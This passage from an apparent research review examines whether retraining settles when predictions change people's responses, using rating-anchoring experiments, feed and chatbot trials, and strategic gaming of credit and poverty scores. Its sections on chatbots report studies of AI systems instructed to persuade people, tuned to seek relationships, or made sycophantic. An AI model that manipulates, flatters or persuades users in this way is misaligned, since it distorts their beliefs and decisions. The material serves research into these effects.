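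The model would also settle in a sensible place if anchoring works as the straight line suggests. Suppose a viewer who would give u stars without a prediction gives (1 − s)u + sm after seeing the prediction m, where s is the slope. The stable prediction solves

m = (1 − s)u + sm,

and for any s other than 1 the solution is m = u. Anchoring of this kind delays learning, but it doesn't bias the final prediction.

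In the comedy experiment, viewers' ratings averaged 2.78 after a prediction of 1.5 and 3.48 after a prediction of 4.5. A straight line through these two averages gives a rough estimate of 3.17 for the stable prediction. Viewers who saw no prediction gave an average rating of 3.22. If a service first predicted 4.5 stars, showed the episode to new viewers in each round and trained only on their ratings, its prediction would move to 3.48, then 3.24, then 3.19. This calculation assumes that the response is linear between the two tested values, which the joke experiment supports but the comedy experiment couldn't test.

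Estimates of ε are less certain, because average ratings give only a lower bound on it. In the joke experiment, the steepest step was between no shift and a shift of +0.5 stars, where ratings rose by 0.27 stars, a slope of 0.54 with a standard error of roughly 0.13. For a model that displays a single number and trains on squared error, the limit on ε is 1, so even this step gives no sign of a violation. But ε may not be below 1, because some people may have moved against the prediction, which an average would not show.

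In the joke experiment, the correlation between the shift in the prediction and the drift in the rating ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across participants, with a mean of 0.37. If the drifts of the person at 0.87 varied about as much as everyone else's, the spread of the shifts implies that this person's slope was about 0.9. A model repeatedly retrained on people like that would converge only slowly. Some of the range is surely noise, since each correlation comes from only 40 ratings, but a service that personalises its predictions can't assume that the average slope of 0.35 holds for every group it distinguishes.

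Anchoring is also hard to correct because it differs between people. If everyone had the same slope, a service could subtract the anchoring from each rating before retraining. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) describes a test of such an adjustment and calls the approach "very problematic", most likely because the effect varies so much between users and items.

### Did the taste change, or only the report?

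A person who gives a joke an extra third of a star may have enjoyed it more, or may have enjoyed it the same amount and picked a higher number. Several results suggest that at least part of the change is in how people report their enjoyment.

The clearest evidence comes from the comedy experiment, where some viewers saw the prediction only after the episode had ended, so it could not have changed how much they enjoyed watching. Among these viewers, those shown a prediction of 4.5 stars gave the episode 3.43 on average, and those shown 1.5 gave it 2.88. This gap of 0.55 stars was not detectably different from the 0.70-star gap among viewers who saw the prediction before watching. Adomavicius and colleagues infer that anchoring probably operates while people are deciding on a rating.

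The 2019 experiments on displays support the same conclusion. When people saw a number and answered with a number, raised and lowered predictions produced ratings 0.79 stars apart. The gap was 0.70 when both the display and the answer were graphical, and 0.55 and 0.49 in the two mismatched combinations. Enjoyment of a joke shouldn't depend on whether the rating scale resembles the display, so some of the effect must come from the act of answering. But about 70% of the effect remained when the formats differed, and that part could reflect a change in either what people reported or what they thought. Viewers may also have taken the prediction as evidence about a programme's quality, which would explain why the tentative wording seemed to weaken the effect.

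None of the three original experiments asked people to rate the same item again later without showing them a prediction. If the shift disappeared in that second rating, the prediction had probably changed only the ratings people reported, not their opinions, whereas a lasting shift would probably mean their opinions had changed, although they might just have remembered their first rating.

Some evidence suggests that ratings reflect lasting tastes. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used MovieLens members' forecasts of how they would rate films they said they hadn't seen. The 551 forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the members' later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions. Some members had in fact rated the film years earlier, and their forecasts had a correlation of 0.67 with those old ratings. These members may have remembered more than they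 reported, but the old ratings could not have been a response to the new forecasts. The 0.34 is not a response slope, because an accurate prediction can correlate with ratings even if nobody looks at it.

Whether a prediction changes the user's enjoyment or only the rating they report makes no immediate difference to retraining. Suppose a user who would otherwise give 3 stars sees a prediction of 4 and gives 3.35. The service records 3.35 in either case and fits the next model to that number. The distribution map describes recorded data, so the slope condition applies in both cases. But if only the report changed, the service can get better at predicting ratings without getting better at predicting enjoyment.

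Whether predictions change people's tastes or only the ratings they report also matters over longer periods, because the theorem assumes that responses depend only on current predictions. A lasting change in taste would violate that assumption, since next year's ratings would depend on this year's predictions. A shift in reported ratings that disappears along with the displayed number would not. The evidence that anchoring occurs at the moment of answering therefore weakly favors convergence, but it also suggests that ratings are a less reliable measure of what people like.

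### Beyond small errors and single sessions

In the experiments with a real recommender, displayed predictions were at most 1.5 stars away from the system's own estimate. Larger errors may not have proportionally larger effects. Cosley and colleagues found that users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions, and people who stop believing a prediction may also stop following it. Their ratings would then level off as the errors became extreme. Ratings could also move back towards what people would have given without seeing a prediction. If they moved back sharply enough, the curve of ratings against displayed predictions would be steepest outside the range that the joke experiment covered.

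The experiments also lasted a single session, and the researchers never retrained the system on the ratings it had influenced, though they did ask how far biased recommendations could pull people if they continued. Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2022), in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, studied this question by simulating a system in which biased ratings became training data. Larger biases did disproportionate harm to what the simulated users consumed, and brief perturbations of a few items had long-lasting effects. In the one-number model with a slope of 0.35, a brief perturbation would fade within a few rounds. One likely reason for the difference is that a recommender also influences what people consume next, and so which ratings it receives. The simulated users responded as programmed, so the result identifies a risk but doesn't measure how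 real users respond.

Nothing is at stake when people rate a joke, and they may be less easily swayed when a judgement matters. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), a randomised trial, found no significant anchoring when reviewers revised their scores after a paper had improved. But the reviewers' anchors were their own earlier scores, not a system's predictions, so the trial is weak evidence about how much people trust predictions.

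Adomavicius and colleagues studied spending in a separate paper, *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, and their later work describes recommendations as influencing economic behaviour as well as ratings. But an effect measured in dollars per star can't be compared with 1, because the prediction and the outcome have different units. To find a slope for purchases, an experimenter would have to vary a displayed probability of buying and record how often people then bought.

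## How much do feeds and chatbots change beliefs and preferences?

The rating experiments measured both predictions and ratings in stars, so the slope relating them could be compared with 1. Researchers measure the effects of feeds and chatbots in degrees of warmth, points of agreement or minutes of use, and none of these units can also measure a change in the order of posts or in a piece of text. Their experiments therefore can't establish that a response is weak enough for retraining to converge. They can show whether people respond at all, whether the response keeps growing as the change to the system grows, and whether the clicks and ratings that a system learns from change as much as attitudes do.

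### Feeds and political attitudes

During the 2020 US election campaign, researchers working with Meta altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. Some users got a chronological feed instead of a ranked one, some saw fewer reshared posts, and some saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), although *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that showing fewer posts from like-minded sources reduced uncivil content. The study of ranked feeds measured feelings about the parties between two weeks and three months after the change, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions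 by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that a later experiment on X shifted some opinions when users moved to the ranked feed, but not when they left it.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a YouTube-like site whose recommendations they could control. They ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more videos, each from a set of four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. The researchers surveyed people about a week before the session and again right after it, and combined the answers into an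 index of policy attitudes from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

These three experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, but almost none of the differences between slanted and balanced recommendations were distinguishable from zero. Both exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 further to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 further to the right. The survey could measure changes in opinion, since the opening video sometimes moved moderates by two or three times the detectable amount. The recommendations had little additional effect, although the slanted and balanced versions differed by only one video in four.

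Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed a narrower part of the feed and did find an effect, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week, after three days without changes. It targeted posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, which made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start. One treatment group saw 91.2% fewer of these posts than its control group, and another saw 23.1% more. People who saw fewer then rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

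The two effects are almost the same size, but the cut removed about ten hostile posts from every hundred in the feed, while the increase added two or three. Adding a hostile post therefore seems to have had over four times the effect of removing one, which would mean that the response is steeper when hostility rises above its usual level than when it falls below it. The intervals are too wide to confirm this, and the same slope in both directions would also fit the data. The added posts also matched each participant's politics and came from other people's feeds, so adding and removing were not exact opposites.

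Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 people. Their browser extension reordered, removed or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election, using one of five rankings meant to favour constructive content or reliable news. Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones saw the ordinary feeds there.

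### Clicks and viewing time

A feed's ranking model learns from clicks, reshares and viewing time, not from thermometer ratings of political parties, and its distribution map describes those behavioural records. Three of these trials measured both attitudes and behaviour.

| Trial | Change to the feed | Attitudes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Three same-side videos in four, instead of two | Mostly undetectable; largest significant shift 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Liberal share of videos chosen: +6 points among liberals, −12 among conservatives |
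| Piccardi and colleagues | 91% fewer or 23% more hostile posts | 2.11 degrees warmer or 2.48 colder towards the other party | No significant change in visits, reshares, favourites or time |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Active minutes per day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 |

The YouTube experiments changed people's behaviour but mostly left their attitudes unchanged. Some moderates also changed how long they watched. In one experiment, slanted recommendations increased watch time by 7.3 minutes for moderates who began with a liberal video. In another, they reduced it by 4.9 minutes for those who began with a conservative video. The Facebook and Instagram studies fit the same pattern. Their changes to ranking and resharing strongly affected which political content people saw and engaged with, according to *Rewarding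 Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025).

The results on X suggest the opposite, but they are weak evidence about engagement. The group that saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in its control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues could detect a two-degree change in warmth but might have missed a large change in resharing.

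Much of the change in video choices could have happened without any change in preferences. The slanted menu always favoured the side of the last video watched, so one choice for the other side reversed the slant. Someone choosing at random would pick the opening video's side 75% of the time at the first choice, then 62.5%, 56% and 53% at the next three. The average is 12 points higher than with balanced menus, as large as the shift among conservatives and twice the shift among liberals.

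How such a shift affects retraining depends on what the service learns from clicks. Suppose users are 1.2 times as likely to click on a video from their own side as one from the other side. This roughly matches the preference Liu and colleagues observed, since participants watched 4 to 5 percentage points more from their own side than if they had chosen at random. A service that compares clicks with the number of times it showed each video will estimate the same 1.2 whatever its menus contain, so retraining will settle at once.

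Another service might give its next menus the same mix as the latest clicks. Each round would then multiply the odds of an own-side video by 1.2. Starting from half, the own-side share would rise to 55%, then 59%, reach 86% after ten rounds, and eventually approach 100%. The users' preferences are the same for both services and never change. If users had no preference and clicked at random, the click-matching service would keep whatever mix it started with, because the response slope would be exactly 1.

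### Chatbots instructed to persuade

Chatbots can move political attitudes much further than the feeds in these trials did, at least when researchers instruct them to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Most participants discussed a political issue with a model that argued for a set position, for nine minutes on average. Their agreement with that position was 9.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than that of people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated an increase of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

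These numbers are differences between the effects of a determined persuader and no persuader, which is a much bigger change than one round of retraining normally makes. The differences between models are more useful. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers treated as equal in size, differed by 3.50 points. That is more than the 3.19 points they predicted for a hundredfold increase in computing power, so an ordinary update to an existing model can change its effect on people more than a large increase in size would.

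The number of factual claims a chatbot makes is a better measure of dose. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points (0.23 to 0.38). In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems shifted attitudes by 13.9 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. Limiting the AI to the debaters' message length and typing speed cut its claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation and reduced its effect by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), or only 0.17 points for each claim removed.

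The lower figure suggests that further claims add less once a conversation already contains many. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the effect rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 would add about as much as going from 20 to 40. This response is steepest when there are few claims, so a trial comparing two chatbots that both make many claims would underestimate the largest slope. The evidence for this shape is indirect because the limit also made the AI's messages shorter and slower, and the researchers didn't vary the number of claims by itself.

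The 2025 experiments also included something close to one round of retraining. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one this model rated highest. Open-source chatbots became 2.32 points more persuasive as a result. But the researchers never retrained the second model on the conversations it had influenced, so the experiments don't show whether the gains would shrink, continue or reverse in later rounds. Theorem 3.5 also would not directly cover the procedure, because the goal was to change opinions rather than predict them.

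As with feeds, a chatbot's effect on people's attitudes is a poor guide to its effect on their behaviour. In the 2026 experiments, talking to an AI fundraiser increased the share of a £1 bonus that people gave to charity by 21.3 percentage points (16.6 to 26.0), compared with 6.6 for professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which covers 17,950 responses, also reports sizeable effects on real petitions and donations, but no sign that effects on attitudes were correlated with effects on behaviour. A company that retrains on donations or purchases therefore can't estimate its response slope from opinion surveys.

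### One chatbot at five intensities

Most of these trials compared two or three systems, or systems that differed in many ways at once. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a single trait in steps. They made a chatbot more or less *relationship-seeking*, meaning inclined to joke, express emotion, share things about itself and show interest in a bond with the user. They did this by adding a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers, to the model's internal activations, with its strength set by a multiplier λ. The model behaved normally at λ = 0, was warmest at 1, and was cold and formal at −1.

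A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking to them as λ rose. The main trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, with about 400 at each level. They talked with the chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold settings (95% interval) | Shape of the response |
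|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | 7.40 (5.35 to 9.45) | Peak at λ = 0.5 |
| How helpful it is | 0.22 (−1.85 to 2.29) | No detectable difference |
| Seeing it as a friend, not a tool | 14.48 (11.67 to 17.28) | Peak at λ = 0.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.83 (3.20 to 8.46) | Peak at λ = 0.5 |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | 4.93 | Straight line |

The same people responded to the same chatbots in three different ways, depending on the question. A developer who retrained only on helpfulness ratings would see almost no response to this trait, while one who retrained on engagement ratings would see them rise until about λ = 0.5 and then fall. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about λ = 0.28, so making it warmer would at first have made it more engaging.

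Because λ is a parameter of the model, this trial also comes closer than the others to measuring ε. The warm and cold settings are 1.5 apart on average, so the 14.48-point difference works out to 9.7 points on the tool-to-friend scale per unit of λ. At least one pair of tested settings must differ by that much per unit, so 9.7 is a lower bound on ε for this scale, ignoring sampling error. Comparing it with the theorem's limit would still require the β and γ of a particular loss.

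A peak does not violate the sensitivity assumption, because ε limits how steep a response is, not which way it goes. Imagine a film service that displays m, the share of viewers it expects to like a film. Viewers distrust very low and very high predictions, and the share who actually like the film is

f(m) = 0.4 + 0.8m(1 − m).

This share is 40% when m is 0 or 1 and rises to 60% when m is one half. Its slope is 0.8(1 − 2m), which lies between −0.8 and 0.8. With squared error, the contraction ratio is therefore 0.8, and retraining settles at about m = 0.59 from any starting point.

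If viewers instead respond with f(m) = 3.2m(1 − m), the curve is still smooth and peaks at one half, but it rises from 0% to 80% and falls back to 0%. The stable prediction is m = 0.6875, where the slope is −1.2. Small errors around it grow and change sign every round, until the predictions alternate between about 0.51 and 0.80.

Kirk and colleagues tested settings half a unit apart, which is enough to show the peak but not how sharply engagement falls after it. Engagement might decline gradually between λ = 0.5 and 1, or it might drop all at once at 0.8. The curves in their figures can't be used to tell which, because they are polynomials fitted to the data and would be smooth either way. They suggest that very warm behaviour puts people off once it exceeds what they expect from a machine. If everyone had the same limit, average engagement would drop suddenly there, but people's limits probably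 differ, which would smooth out the average, as with half-star ratings.

The response to flattery has a different shape. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares an objective chatbot with an ordinary baseline and with softly and strongly sycophantic versions. On a five-point scale, people rated the objective chatbot's respect for them 0.78 points lower than the baseline's, 0.71 lower than the soft version's and 0.81 lower than the strong version's. The other three received almost the same ratings, perhaps because the baseline was already quite sycophantic. A trial that compared only the baseline with the strong version would have found no response, although people responded clearly to the objective chatbot. The four levels of sycophancy are labels with no measured distance between them, so the steepness of the response is unknown.

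### When a small average hides a large response

ε is the size of an effect relative to the change in the system that caused it, so the small effects of feeds on political attitudes don't by themselves show that ε is small. Slanting one recommendation in four for 23 minutes may leave attitudes unchanged because people resist persuasion, or because the system changed so little. Only trials with several sizes of change can separate these explanations.

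Some responses also take longer to appear than a short trial allows. In a separate study by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot. A month later, those who had used a warm chatbot were only 0.88 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After four weeks of daily conversations, the difference was 4.93 points. The researchers randomised the setting of λ within each study but did not randomise people between the two studies. If they had run only the single-session study, they would have reported no effect on this belief.

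Feeds can change people's immediate reactions even when their general attitudes appear unchanged. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, users rated their feelings after each tweet. Tweets chosen to maximise engagement left them feeling better about their own political side and worse about the other than tweets from a chronological feed did. On X, Piccardi and colleagues found that seeing fewer hostile posts lowered anger by 5.05 points on a 100-point scale while people were scrolling, and seeing more raised it by 5.13. In the survey afterwards, neither group's emotions differed significantly from those of its control group. A system that retrains on immediate reactions would learn from the larger, short-lived response.

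Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel in the average but not in the earth mover's distance, and a chatbot can produce them when instructed to. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes one that was told to raise people's ratings of how immoral an act was if the ratings started below 5 on a nine-point scale, and to lower them if they started above 5.

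In an experiment on decisions, people moved in opposite directions without any such instructions. A table in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) separates people by whether they initially leaned towards the "up" or the "down" choice. In the first half of the tasks, chatting with an ordinary model moved those who leaned up by −0.087 and those who leaned down by 0.092 (standard error 0.034 for each). A more sycophantic model moved these groups by only 0.017 and 0.013. If the groups were equal in size, the average outcome would differ by about 0.01 between the two models, but the typical person's outcome would differ by about 0.09.

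The earth mover's distance can also miss changes if the service records only outcomes. If half of the users change their rating from 2 stars to 4 and the other half from 4 to 2, the overall distribution stays the same and the distance is zero. If the service also recorded users' features, and those of the two groups were far enough apart, the distance would be 2 stars, and a personalised model would have to change its prediction for every user.

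## Do people respond smoothly to scores and cut-offs?

People in the rating and feed experiments had little to gain from influencing the system, whereas someone who needs a loan has a lot to gain. Lenders, welfare agencies and schools often turn a score into a yes-or-no decision by comparing it with a cut-off, which gives anyone just on the wrong side a reason to change the behaviour that the score measures. Computer scientists call the study of such responses *strategic classification*. The sensitivity assumption rules out any jump in the data as the model changes, so it seems most likely to fail at cut-offs.

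### Applicants who know the rule exactly

Most theoretical work on strategic classification assumes that applicants know the rule and change their score only if approval is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, worked out what this assumption implies for the distribution of scores.

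Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 620. Approval is worth $300 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $10 to obtain. Someone at 600 pays $200 to reach 620 and gains $100 overall. Someone at 585 would have to pay $350, so they stay at 585. Nobody pays for a score above 620, because the extra points bring no benefit. Everyone who started between 590 and 620 therefore ends up at exactly 620, which leaves a spike at the cut-off and an empty gap below it.

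Two common refinements of the model do not remove this pattern. If some applicants face higher costs than others, fewer of them raise their scores, but those who do still aim for 620. If applicants choose an almost-best response, some overshoot the cut-off, but none stop short of it, because they would waste money on points that don't get them approved.

### Why a few unresponsive applicants remove every stable cut-off

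The spike and the gap make the lender's choice of cut-off fragile. Suppose applicants' original scores are spread evenly over the relevant range, and the chance of repayment rises steadily with the original score, passing 50% at 600. Suppose also that raising a score doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. A lender that wants as few wrong decisions as possible would choose a cut-off of 600 if nobody responded to it.

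If everyone responds, a cut-off of 620 is stable. The people in the spike started between 590 and 620, so they are more likely than not to repay, and the lender would lose by raising the cut-off and rejecting them. Lowering it slightly would change nothing, because no one scores just below 620.

Now suppose that 1% of applicants never change their scores. They are the only people in the gap, and those between 600 and 620 will probably repay, so the lender lowers the cut-off to 600 to admit them. But applicants who started between 570 and 600 then raise their scores to 600, forming a new spike of people who probably won't repay. The lender raises the cut-off to 601 to exclude them, most of them raise their scores to match, and the lender raises it again to 602. This continues until about 615, where the people in the spike are good enough risks to admit. The applicants who never change their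 scores then make 600 look best again, and the cycle restarts.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no cut-off is even locally stable in this kind of setting if some share of applicants, however small, never responds and the rest respond perfectly. The cycle gets wider as that share shrinks. In this example, the cut-off climbs to about 607 before falling back if 90% of applicants never respond, about 612 if 50% never respond, and about 615 if 1% never respond.

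### Adding mistakes to the model

Jagadeesan and colleagues treat this fragility as a reason to doubt the model of perfectly informed applicants. Their alternative, *noisy response*, assumes that each applicant reacts to the real cut-off plus a random, normally distributed error. Suppose the real cut-off is 620 and an applicant has a score of 600. If they believe the cut-off is 610, they move to 610 and the lender rejects them. If they believe it is 625, they gain five more points than they need. If they believe it is 640, they don't move, because 40 points would cost more than the loan is worth. The error affects which score applicants aim for, not how accurately they reach it, so nobody spends more than approval is worth.

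These mistakes spread out the spike and put some people back in the gap. The number of wrong decisions then varies smoothly with both the cut-off the lender is considering and the one that produced the data. Under that condition, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that at least one locally stable cut-off exists, whether or not some applicants never respond. This result is weaker than Theorem 3.5 because it doesn't show that the stable cut-off is unique or that retraining will reach it. In their simulations, however, noise reduced the large oscillations that retraining produced with perfectly informed applicants.

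Jagadeesan and colleagues' main observational evidence for smoothness comes from American credit scores. In a 2003 dataset, scores ranged from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly required at least 620 for loans at the best rates. The distribution showed no visible spike or gap at 620. This is evidence against a population of perfectly informed applicants facing one cut-off, but there are other explanations, some of which they acknowledge. Lenders used different cut-offs, varied interest rates instead of just approving or refusing, and looked at more than the score. Borrowers may also have had little precise control over their scores. And a single snapshot can't show how the distribution would have changed if lenders had moved the cut-off to 640.

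### A field experiment in Kenya

Jagadeesan and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which people responded to a scoring rule for money. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a smartphone app that resembled the lending apps popular in Kenya, which score borrowers by how they use their phones. The 1,557 participants in Nairobi let the app record information such as how many calls and texts they made and received. Each week, the app offered them a randomly assigned challenge, which they had to accept before seeing it so that they couldn't drop out because they disliked a particular challenge.

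Some challenges rewarded a single behaviour, such as sending texts. Others offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if the app classified the participant as, for example, a high earner. Some participants also saw the formula in plain language, with sliders that showed their payment for different amounts of phone use. The table shows how behaviour when participants tried to look like high earners differed from behaviour in weeks without incentives.

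| Weekly behaviour | Payment per action (US cents) | Change with formula hidden (standard error) | Change with formula disclosed (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | +0.625 | −6.6 (9.9) | +11.8 (9.1) |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395 | +14.4 (16.4) | −15.7 (15.0) |
| Incoming texts | +0.065 | +12.0 (20.6) | −11.9 (18.8) |

Participants changed their calls and outgoing texts in the unprofitable direction when the formula was hidden and in the profitable direction when it was disclosed. But all six differences could easily be due to chance.

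Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people respond with high variance, and they say people in field experiments have both overshot and undershot a decision boundary. The Kenyan results don't establish either claim. The standard errors in the table measure uncertainty about the average change, not how much people differed from one another. The experiment also tested responses to a sloping reward rather than a cut-off, so people had no boundary to overshoot or undershoot. Payments followed a straight line between a minimum of 50 shillings and a maximum of 1,000, according to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the study.

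It does show that people respond when they know what earns money. In the single-behaviour challenges, each extra cent per text led participants to send about 24.5 more texts a week, an effect far too large to be chance. For weekend calls to people outside their contacts, the increase was only 1.2. Participants also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that changing behaviour was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile as for someone at the 10th, after adjusting the individual estimates to reduce noise.

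The figure of 24.5 texts for each cent of payment is a rough lower bound on ε if the model's parameters are payments and the data are numbers of actions. Whether it is too large for convergence depends on the loss. A survey would have suggested a response about 100 times weaker, because Björkegren and colleagues estimated a cost of changing outgoing texts that was about 100 times higher from hypothetical survey questions than from the experiment.

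The experiment randomised the payment rate for each behaviour over six values, two of them penalties, a design that can reveal a curve or a jump in the response. But Björkegren and colleagues fitted a model in which the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. This makes the response proportional to the payment by construction, so the fitted model isn't evidence that real responses are linear.

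### A smooth response can still be too strong

Disclosing the formula raised the typical error of the standard prediction rules by 23%, from $4.00 to $4.93, across rules for income, intelligence and phone activity. The average payment was about $3. As with the simulated loan applicants, adjusting the intercept could offset the error if everyone changed by the same amount. Differences in how much people change are harder to correct, because they obscure the information the model uses to make predictions.

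A model with one feature shows how. Suppose it predicts income from the number of calls, and retraining would find a weight of 1 if nobody gamed it. People add calls in proportion to the weight w, but some add more than others, for reasons unrelated to their income or their usual number of calls. Let a be the variance that this gaming adds when w = 1, as a multiple of the natural variance in calls. Because the added variance is proportional to w², least-squares regression on the new data gives

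wₜ₊₁ = 1/(1 + awₜ²).

If a = 1, retraining settles at a weight of about 0.68. If a = 10, it ends up alternating between about 0.89 and 0.11. When the weight is high, people game so much that calls barely predict income, so the next model nearly ignores them. People then stop gaming, and calls become informative again. In general, small deviations from the stable weight shrink only if gaming adds less variance there than calls have naturally. We can't tell from the Kenyan averages whether this condition holds, because a few people who respond very strongly can add most of the variance.

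Björkegren and colleagues found the same kind of alternation in a simulation with three behaviours, where retraining on the latest data switched between high and low weights on the behaviour that was easiest to change. They chose the numbers to show how standard methods can fail, so the simulation doesn't show how common such failures are. But the simulated people responded in proportion to the weights, so the alternation did not come from a jump in their behaviour.

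### The spike in Colombia's poverty scores

Colombia's government used a poverty score to decide who was eligible for social programmes, including health insurance. Households qualified if their score was low enough. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp discontinuity emerged in the distribution of scores, exactly at the eligibility threshold. It coincided with the release of the formula to local officials and was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive.

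The officials seem to have been responsible for much of this. An earlier version of *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* reports that some households had their scores lowered, and Camacho and Conover describe the behaviour as corrupt. Unlike most borrowers, an official with the formula could work out which answers would put a household just under the threshold and then record them. According to Björkegren and colleagues, the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget, and anecdotes also described families hiding assets or borrowing children.

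The Colombian data therefore came much closer to the model of perfectly informed applicants than the credit data did, probably because the people changing the scores knew the exact rule and had exact control over the answers. In Kenya, disclosure gave participants exact knowledge of the rule, but they couldn't fully control how many texts they received.

The spike appeared when officials learned the formula, which was after the government had begun using it. The distribution map assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but here the data also depended on who knew how the model worked. An experiment that measured the response before the formula's release would have greatly underestimated the later response.

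### A spike is not a jump in the distribution map

A single cut-off can produce a sharp spike in the distribution of scores, as in Colombia. The sensitivity assumption allows such a spike and rules out only a sudden change in the whole distribution when the cut-off changes slightly.

Take the perfectly informed applicants again, and suppose that each of them can raise their score by up to r points. Let h be the peak density of their original scores, meaning the largest share of applicants per point. When the lender raises the cut-off by a small amount δ, applicants move in two ways:

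1. Most people in the spike follow the cut-off up. They make up at most a share rh of all applicants, and each moves by δ, so they add at most rhδ to the earth mover's distance.
2. People at the bottom of the old range can no longer reach the cut-off, so they keep their original scores. They make up at most a share hδ, and each ends up at most r points lower than before. This also adds at most rhδ.

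A few people just above the old cut-off also have to move up, but their contribution is proportional to δ², and the total including them is still at most 2rhδ. The sensitivity ε is therefore at most about 2rh.

If original scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 points, h is about 0.004. With a reach of 30 points, ε is at most 0.24. Raising the cut-off by one point makes about 12% of applicants move up by one point and about 0.4% fall back by 30 points, and each group contributes 0.12 to the total. An agency that sets every cut-off at the average score of the previous round's applicants minimises squared error, for which β = γ. Theorem 3.5 then guarantees that its cut-off would settle, despite the spike.

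With β = γ and normally distributed scores, the bound stays below 1 only if people can move their scores by less than about 1.25 standard deviations. Officials who can write down any answers they like may well be able to move a household's score further than that.

For the lender that counts wrong decisions, the problem is the loss. Each decision is either right or wrong, so an applicant's loss stays flat as the cut-off changes and then jumps when the cut-off passes their score. The loss has no curvature, so γ is zero, and no finite β limits how fast it changes. With 12% of applicants at exactly 620, raising the cut-off from 620 to 621 would reverse 12% of the lender's decisions at once. This explains how a lender can cycle between 600 and 615 even though a small change in its cut-off moves the data only slightly. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that bounded sensitivity does not guarantee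 a stable point for this kind of loss.

Lenders often train on a smooth loss and apply a cut-off afterwards. Suppose a logistic regression estimates the log-odds of repayment as b + wx, where x is the score, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is at least 50%. The cut-off is then −b/w. If w is 0.02, changing b by 0.1 moves the cut-off by 5 points, but if w is 0.002, the same change moves it by 50. Sensitivity to the parameters therefore has no upper limit if w can be arbitrarily close to zero. Gaming can push w towards zero by weakening the link between scores and repayment. A smooth loss helps, but the lender also has to keep w away from zero.

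### How individual jumps average out

People can also have their own thresholds. For example, each viewer of a film might give it 3 stars until the displayed prediction passes their threshold, and 4 stars after that. The more widely these thresholds are spread, the better the jumps in individual ratings average out.

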